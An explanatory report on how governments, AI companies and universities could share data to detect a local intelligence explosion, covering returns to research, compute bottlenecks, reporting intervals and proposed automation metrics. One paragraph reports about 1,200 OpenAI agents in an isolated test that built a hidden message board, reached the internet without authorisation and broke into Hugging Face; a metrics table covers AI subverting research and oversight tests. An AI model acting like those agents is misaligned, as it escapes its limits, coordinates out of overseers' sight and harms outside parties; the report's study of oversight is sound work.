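# Sharing information between governments, AI companies and universities to detect a local intelligence explosion

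## What is a local intelligence explosion, and who would know of it first?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. It is local if one company, project or country goes through it and pulls ahead while the rest of the world continues at its old pace. In a distributed acceleration, many developers would speed up together, and the change would show in papers, products and prices across the industry. The first evidence of a local explosion would be in a single organisation's records, but the officials with authority to act on it, and many of the experts able to interpret it, work elsewhere.

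### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to work on the design of a better one. The version that people still cite is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though Good added the condition that it be docile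 enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later debate is about whether that certainty is justified. His argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on its designer, but it doesn't establish by how much. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement an AI system would produce if it worked on improving AI.

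Suppose *w* units of work yield only log(*w*) units of improvement. Reinvesting that improvement raises the yield only to log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky called this outcome a fizzle. If improvement is roughly proportional to work, growth resembles that of an ordinary economy, though perhaps faster. If returns are much better than proportional, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

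Yudkowsky illustrated the thresholds with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Because a small share of the neutrons came out late, the reaction at *k* = 1.0006 doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he noted that Fermi had calculated in advance at which layer of uranium the pile would become critical, which nobody can do for AI. Economists now use the returns to research effort, *r*, which is above 1 if growing AI research labour outruns diminishing returns and below 1 if progress fades.

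Good's machine also had to beat people at everything, which is more than the argument needs. Yudkowsky noted that a system could be very good at computer science but poor at charismatic manipulation of people, and that this might be enough for an intelligence explosion. The current argument builds on this point and concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, such as writing code, running experiments, proposing ideas and checking results.

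*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include academics and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes a feedback loop. AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Older technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design software, but this loop may be new in how much of the work it includes. As AI systems take over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

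Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. On these figures, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies, which train some of the most capable AI models, employ thousands of human researchers.

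The estimate is best read as an upper limit. It assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the whole daily output goes to research and none to customers. The 20 million researchers would also do less than 20 million times the work of one, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers to run experiments, and adding researchers would not shorten some tasks, such as a three-month training run. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles. In September 2026 they judged that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

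The loop can run through hardware or software. Producing more and better chips requires factories and construction that take years. Software improvements (to algorithms, code, training data and the way a laboratory organises its work) avoid this delay because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Yudkowsky had this contrast in mind in 2013 when he described an AI reinvesting its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first". Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a software-driven explosion.

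The difference is in visibility as well as speed. Outsiders can see a factory being built, because somebody has to pour concrete, order machines and sign a contract for electricity. But a company that finds a way to get twice as much out of the computers it already owns does not have to buy or build anything that outsiders could count.

### Local or distributed: the positions of Hanson and Yudkowsky

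Take-off usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued mainly about whether one project could go through take-off alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts along with a live debate from 2011. For the live debate, they agreed to judge the question by whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky said they would, and Hanson said they would not.

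Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret, until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not take over any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

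Hanson also argued that a leader's margin grows where quality depends on a few crucial choices, or where winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks where firms need inputs from each other, share standards, or leak information that others can copy. He thought farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than the origin of life had, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over a few million years, but growth rates have risen greatly, suddenly and permanently only three times, so one more new factor is unlikely to cause a fourth such rise.

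Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions and added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's tools assisted human brains without changing them, but an AI able to rewrite the part of itself that does the designing could compound its gains inside a single project. Yudkowsky concluded that "You can't count on warning, or time to react."

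Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had much evidence. Hanson had one case, Engelbart, and a small sample of three growth transitions, while nobody had seen Yudkowsky's mechanism work in a machine. Both also wrote before the present generation of AI. Hanson's opening summary of Yudkowsky's view, for example, is that a hand-coded program would become superpowerful.

The analysis of what makes an explosion local has lasted. In 2013 Yudkowsky approached it by asking why, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the leading economy is not vastly ahead of the next. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because human genes for better brains never spread to chimpanzees.

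He then described two extremes. In the extremely local one, a handful of leading projects leave most of their research unpublished, their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another, and the first project to take off does so through an algorithm that nobody else has. A lead of seven days can then grow into a large technological gap. In the extremely global one, many projects have similar designs, an inventor earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it, and laggards catch up by using knowledge that is easy to acquire, as China did.

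These are the ends of several scales, and a real case could be high on one and low on another. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local end, mostly because he expected returns large enough to outweigh the other conditions. He had moved some way towards Hanson's view because of the fast progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their improvements. He also thought the balance between the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide which one happens.

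Hanson and Yudkowsky both list secrecy as a condition, Hanson in terms of leaks and Yudkowsky in terms of unpublished research. The secrecy that lets a project keep its lead also keeps outsiders from seeing that it has one, so the more local an explosion is, the less of it outsiders can see.

### Why the first evidence lies inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public can use it and sometimes without any release at all. It is the obvious first use for a model that is good at AI research. The company has the code, the computers and the unsolved problems, and it gains an advantage from every month that its staff have the model and its rivals don't. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the relevant data will exist only within the companies automating AI research, and that a great deal of automation could take place without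 anyone outside seeing it.

Public evidence therefore lags behind a company's internal progress, and the company controls how long the lag is. Researchers can test a model only once it is on sale. By then, its developer may have been using it for months to build the next one, and those months matter most in a take-off.

However, a company can hold this evidence without knowing what it means. It has logs of what its AI systems did, records of how it used its computing power, and staff who notice that their work has changed. Someone has to combine these into a measurement, and Chan and colleagues find that the companies that track such things do so incompletely and unevenly. Automation makes this harder, because people who do less of the research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice that something is wrong.

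Internal use of AI can also go wrong and affect outsiders before they receive any report of it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. But they set up a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

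### Who holds what, and who needs it

| | Holds | Lacks | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | Internal data on models, staff, experiments and computing power | A public mandate; an independent check on their own readings | From governments: common reporting rules, somewhere to send a warning, intelligence about threats. From researchers: methods and criticism |
| **Governments** | Legal powers, public money, contact with other states | Technical sight of work inside companies | From companies: regular figures and prompt incident reports. From researchers: help in judging both |
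| **Universities and non-profit researchers** | Methods of measurement; independence | Access to internal data and unreleased models | From companies: data or supervised access. From governments: funding and legal backing for access |

In practice, the table's rows overlap. The economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. A researcher who depends on a company for access or salary is also less independent than the table suggests.

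Most proposals concern information that companies would share with others. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, because the existing mandatory frameworks either cover internal research use poorly or fail to specify which figures to report. Without such data, Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of *r* the paper relies on, had to measure research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. A company could supply the actual number of researchers and the number of AI systems working alongside them.

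Companies also need to receive information. A company whose research is accelerating cannot tell from its own records whether its competitors' research is accelerating too, so it cannot know whether the explosion is local. A government that receives comparable figures from all the companies can work this out. It can also warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is after its models, which the company may be unable to discover itself. And companies have reason to want to know how officials will use their reports. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours.

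University researchers can help both companies and governments interpret measures of AI progress. A company that measures its own progress chooses the definition, collects the data and has a commercial interest in the result. An outside economist or computer scientist can tell both the company and the official about to rely on its figure that a rising share of AI-written code does not establish that research is going faster.

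To judge whether a local intelligence explosion is likely, it helps to know how far shortages of computing power or data slow research, which tasks are hard to automate, and how a company divides its spending between human staff, experiments and AI labour. These facts change slowly enough that figures a few months old would still be useful, and university researchers could do much of the analysis.

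Detecting the start of a local intelligence explosion requires tracking trends, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Old data are nearly worthless for this, because if a year's progress takes a few weeks, an annual report is soon out of date. Detection is also difficult because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet settled on a precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun.

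Deciding on a response takes even more specific knowledge. To understand the risk of losing control of AI systems, Chan and colleagues ask for reports on how a company decides to widen internal deployment, where the systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees them, and what incidents have occurred. A government would need the same reports to choose a response. It would also need facts that no single company has: how close the competitors are, what the law permits, and what the consequences of a delay would be. One option the paper raises is to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. An official would then have to know which data centre runs the research, which jobs on its machines are part of it, and who there can stop them.

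## Could one company pull ahead unseen, and how quickly would a warning have to travel?

For one company to go through an intelligence explosion alone, its discoveries would have to stay inside the company and build on one another faster than rivals could copy them. Companies can keep discoveries secret for a few months. Whether that is long enough depends on how sharply AI research would accelerate, which nobody has measured well.

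### What keeps a lead inside a company, and what spreads it

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by AI systems that write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody could have worked this out from its chip purchases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure in a review of the public data on AI research. The nine economists and AI researchers, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no data on what companies spend on running AI systems for research and very little on the computing power behind models trained since 2024.

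If a company were getting ahead in this way, its releases should eventually improve in larger steps than its rivals' do, and it should become reluctant to use scarce computing power to serve customers. Even those signs could be hard to read. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) that new models used to come out every six to nine months, and that this fell to every three to four months after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In his cautious case, automated research cuts the interval to one or two months, but he thought companies might not change their version numbers that often, for marketing reasons.

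An acceleration might also be too narrow to notice. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term, in tasks where a computer can check the answer. A company could then be improving its algorithms rapidly while its products were little more useful to a hospital or a law firm than before, and an official watching revenue or productivity figures would see nothing unusual.

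Some recent evidence suggests instead that competitors can stay close behind a leading company. Anson Ho noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less computing power for training. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026.

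AI companies also get ideas from outside. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the example of residual connections, which carry information past layers of a neural network and were used in computer vision before language models. They caution that an outside idea may be much less useful to a frontier company because nobody knows whether it works at the scale of frontier models. Companies own a growing share of the chip clusters that could test it.

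People also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so at the end of each year at least half the employees were new, and many must have learned their skills elsewhere. Fewer methods would spread this way if AI systems took over the research, because they don't change employers.

If ideas keep spreading like this, rivals should match each advance within months, and the lag of open-weight models should stay near four months or shrink. A lag of eight or twelve months would be evidence that advances were staying local. But this lag is measured from a closed model's release. If the developer had used the model internally for six months before release, a follower four months behind the release would be ten months behind the developer.

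The need to pay for chips limits how long a company could stay quiet. Cunningham and colleagues write that investors' expectations currently fund more of the research than sales do, so a company could hold back its best model for a while if its investors agreed, though they would presumably want to know why.

### Would each gain be enough to produce the next?

How large a lead could become in a few months depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues set out the usual model in their supplement:

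dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of software, for instance how much research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

Suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is *r*, which is why the threshold is 1.

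The proportional step works well for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. For improvements that make it more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a more capable system counts as proportionally more researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* by comparing the growth in published papers with the rate of software improvement in each of three fields. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals extend well below 1, and the third starts only just above it.

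The data behind these estimates are weak. Paper counts miss work that spills over from other fields, and Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they assumed steady progress. They suspect that including academic work would raise *r*, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. The average of the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, despite any duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call this result unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either value alone.

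They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold, and training efficiency about threefold. Weighting computing power at two thirds of research spending gives an *r* of about 0.96, just on the other side of the threshold.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reviews earlier estimates of this kind and finds the evidence inconclusive. It still says that returns could plausibly be high enough for growth to keep accelerating, and that developers should prepare for this. That seems a fair reading of the later estimates too.

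### What could hold the loop back

One assumption is that extra research labour always helps, but less and less when the stock of chips for experiments is fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under the standard version of this assumption, all their estimates of *r* should be divided by three. Every central estimate then falls below 1, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above it.

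Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more or better labour, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

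Using raw computing power, they got 2.58. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, they got −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

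The data are also thin on the quantity that matters most, the share of computing power used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its R&D computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would affect the result little, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, that could invalidate the result. Any of the four companies could supply its real figures.

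A shortage of chips might also take effect late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson used a formula in which labour and computing power are mild complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That still allows a tenfold acceleration, which would turn a year's progress into about five weeks. A reader objected in the comments that the balance of labour and computing power had already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling against his simple formula, but was less sure that it worked against one based on near-frontier experiments.

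These estimates also all come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, so some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have needed the bigger machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. If much of the progress was like that, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the past suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers found algorithms suited to large machines because their employers were building them. With a fixed stock, they might have looked for other algorithms. Forecasts need an assumption about this, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress.

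Some research tasks may resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an intelligence explosion in which AI systems have to take over a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, while automating more tasks without efficiency gains spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the outcome depends on whichever is lower.

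Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns against reading that share as a probability. On these figures, slow gains in efficiency are a bigger obstacle than the tasks that only humans can do. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it can't be used to tell whether a company would run short of chips for experiments.

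Waiting for training runs to finish could also limit the pace of an intelligence explosion. If software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, and every further doubling needed a new three-month run, progress could never be more than one and a half times as fast as it is today. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the usual reply, that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient and could continue to shorten them. Chan and colleagues add that a company can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, but they concede that nobody knows how far these methods would go. Of all the objections, the one about training time has the least data on either side.

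### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, in September 2026, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips. The ECI is a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers think the staff were very likely overestimating. They conclude that the feedback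 is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, since recent points seem to have raised productivity more than earlier ones.

The margin between the staff survey's 9 per cent and the 15 per cent threshold is less safe than it looks. The threshold is based on software becoming three times as efficient each year and research inputs growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate by Ho that puts efficiency gains across the whole of development at tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the survey figure. Faster growth in research inputs would raise it again, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that inputs have been growing faster. The companies know both growth rates far better than anyone outside.

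A rise in speed, even one as large as the rough doubling of pace that METR later estimated at Anthropic, also does not prove that the loop is sustaining itself. AI may be good at improving one part of the process and then run out of improvements to make there. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, and an early one could look just like the start of an explosion.

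### How much could happen between two reports?

As an illustration, Chan and colleagues apply their model to a case where AI systems take over all AI research on day one and no bottleneck appears. Under both assumptions, software quality first doubles after 4.5 months. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about 15 days. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

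The number of doublings that pass between reports then depends on how often a company has to report, and when:

| Reporting interval | Doublings in the first report | Doublings in a report ending at month 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Nearly 4 | No second report until month 24 |
| Quarterly | About two thirds of one | Between 3 and 4 |
| Monthly | About a fifth of one | Between 1 and 2 |

The first annual report would also be misleading. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would produce 2.7 doublings in a year, so a total of nearly four would look like just a very good year. But by the end of that year, a doubling would take about two months. If the company then needed three months to compile and check the report, a doubling would take about five weeks by the time officials read it.

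Quarterly reports would work well at the beginning, when less than one doubling happens between reports, and badly near the end. It is more useful to decide what should trigger a warning than how often to report. In this example, the pace of progress reaches twice its starting level between months nine and ten. A company that warned officials then would give them about seven months before progress was ten times as fast as at the start. If it waited until the pace had risen fivefold, in month 15, they would have two months.

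These dates shouldn't be taken as a forecast. With the same *r* but a more plausible λ of 1 instead of 1.40, the tenfold point moves from month 17 to about month 23. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and an annual report would be frequent enough. The formula also eventually breaks down, because it fits infinitely many doublings into less than 19 months. Real automation would arrive in stages, giving observers earlier signs but leaving them unsure which month to count as the first.

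By the same arithmetic, a rival that stayed exactly four months behind would trail by less than one doubling of software quality at the start and by more than four doublings, or roughly twentyfold, near month 17. The leader could gain this advantage without keeping its methods secret for any longer than companies seem to manage now.

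## Which measurements would show that one had begun?

A company can warn officials that the pace of its research has doubled only if somebody is measuring it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work.

The metrics come from experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of daily operations, and facts about a company's organisation and spending. The paper rates how feasible each metric would be to collect and how sensitive it is, which affects whether a company would share it.

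| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experimental** | AI performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Whether oversight catches an AI told to subvert research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
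| **Survey-based** | Staff reports of AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| **Operational** | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Incidents of AI subverting real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| **Organisational** | Headcount and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
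| | Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| | Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The subversion tests, misalignment tests, defects, incidents and permission lists are mainly about oversight. They help show whether people could still notice and correct mistakes if research sped up. They are weak evidence that it has sped up, although a company that lets AI systems launch large training runs without approval has probably automated much of its research.

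### What AI systems can do, and at what cost

Companies publish how well their models do on AI research tasks, such as writing software, running machine-learning experiments and replicating published papers. If researchers know how long each task takes a skilled person, they can also calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in 50 per cent of attempts (or 80 per cent, for a stricter measure). Both measures should rise before an explosion starts, because AI systems have to be able to do the research before they can take it over. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues note that if this continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete tasks that take an expert several months.

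Scores can also rise because the answers have leaked into a model's training data, or because the testers have given the model better tools. Most tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing what to research. A test also can't show an acceleration once every new model gets nearly full marks on it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

A more expensive version of the metric compares how people alone, AI systems alone and mixed teams perform on the same tasks. If mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. If AI systems alone do best, the company could automate more. Either result could be awkward to publish, because a win for mixed teams undermines the marketing of AI agents, and a win for AI alone could cause public concern about jobs or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

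Computing efficiency is a more direct measure of progress. Researchers choose a test score and compare the computing power models needed to reach it last year and this year. If this year's models need half as much, efficiency has doubled. An explosion should produce large gains that continue from one year to the next. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want separate efficiency figures for training models and for running them.

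The answer depends heavily on which score researchers choose. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Efficiency gains also depend on scale. In one comparison, the transformer's efficiency advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when training runs became 30 times as large. Efficiency can even improve while ability stalls, for example if scoring 50 per cent on a test takes less compute every year but no model scores above 75 per cent.

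A company in the lead may want to advertise its efficiency, while one that is behind may prefer to hide it. Both would find it easier to contribute to an industry average, but an average would obscure the differences between companies that would show an explosion was local.

### What staff can report

Staff surveys are cheap, and companies don't mind sharing the results. A survey might ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, how many hours a week it saves, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. In an explosion the reported gains should rise quickly, but they can also rise because a tool is new and exciting, or stop rising because people have got used to it.

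People are not very good at judging their own productivity. In early 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and not on others. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may be out of date, but people could still misjudge the size of the effect.

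METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey was poor evidence because of the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In informal polls in autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff reported gains of up to twelvefold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence too, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

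A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Suppose AI makes coding twelve times as fast, and coding takes up half of a researcher's time. The whole job then takes 54 per cent as long as before, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much work. Waiting for chips or for a colleague's decision would reduce that gain.

Recording researchers' activity with software makes it harder to misjudge how they spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a program that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI system and checking its output. As automation advances, people will probably spend less time doing research and more time directing and reviewing AI systems. A change in company priorities could have a similar effect, and the program would miss work done away from the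 screen, such as solving a problem on the walk home. Staff may also object to the monitoring, and a detailed breakdown could reveal the company's strategy.

Review time is more informative when divided by the amount of work reviewed. If AI systems produce ten times as much code and staff spend twice as long checking it, each piece of code gets a fifth of the review time it used to.

The other survey is about major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, and when to deploy a model. For each decision, staff would record whether AI had supplied some of the analysis, drafted the options, or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. In an explosion, staff should adopt AI recommendations this way more often. A company could add these questions to its existing process for approving training runs. But researchers might play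 down AI's role to protect their reputations, and a company that leaves decisions to AI before AI is good at making them may not speed up at all. The answers would also reveal how the company plans, so the paper rates them highly sensitive.

If a single task left to people, such as setting the overall direction, were holding back progress, automating it could make a dramatic difference. This survey could detect that difference, while most of the other metrics would barely change because almost everything else was already automated.

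### Where the people, chips and money go

Headcount seems to be the simplest sign that AI is replacing researchers, though it can mislead. Companies would count their AI researchers by team, leaving out people who build products or work in sales, marketing and law. If AI lets a few researchers do the work of many, the number should eventually fall. But it may well rise first, because people who do the tasks that still need humans become more valuable as AI does the rest. A company close to full automation could still be hiring. Headcount also changes with funding, the job market and company strategy.

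The paper also suggests tracking differences in researchers' performance, which should widen if some people use AI much more effectively than others. Performance is hard to measure, and publishing a substitute such as salaries could cause trouble between colleagues. Headcount is less secret, because outsiders can roughly count employees on LinkedIn.

The most informative measurement may be how a company divides its computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. Companies probably track this closely already. Internal inference means running trained models for the company's own use, including the coding and research agents that staff use. If AI systems were doing more of the research, internal inference should grow faster than service to customers, whereas both would grow if the company were only getting bigger. A more efficient model could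 hide the change by doing the same work on fewer chips, and so could pressure from investors to move chips back to paying customers. In 2024, many companies stopped publishing even the computing power used for initial training, and the paper rates the full breakdown as highly sensitive.

The capital share comes from ordinary accounts:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

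Computing's share of a company's total spending, which also includes salaries and other costs, should rise as chips do work that salaried people used to do. It also rises if the company trains a bigger model, pays more for the same chips or wastes them. When the share is already high, it changes little even if spending on computing grows a lot. If computing takes 90 per cent of the budget, doubling the spending on it while everything else stays the same raises the share to just under 95 per cent. The figure is only moderately confidential, since it doesn't reveal any technique, and it is one of the easiest to collect.

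### One set of figures, two explanations

As an invented example, suppose a company reports the following figures over a year:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips used for internal inference** | 40,000 | 58,000 | 83,000 | 120,000 |
| **Capital share of R&D spending** | 80% | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| **Efficiency gain over the previous 12 months** | 3.0-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.6-fold | 4.0-fold |

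An official looking for an intelligence explosion could easily conclude that one had begun here. Three times as many chips are running AI systems for the staff, spending is shifting from salaries to computing, and efficiency is improving faster, presumably because the AI systems are finding better methods.

But a large delivery of chips could explain all three rows. Suppose the company opened a data centre, gave every research team three times as many chips, and increased its payroll by half. Staff then ran more AI agents because they had more chips. The capital share rose because the computing bill grew faster than the payroll. Efficiency rose because the company trained bigger models, and some of its existing methods worked better at that scale.

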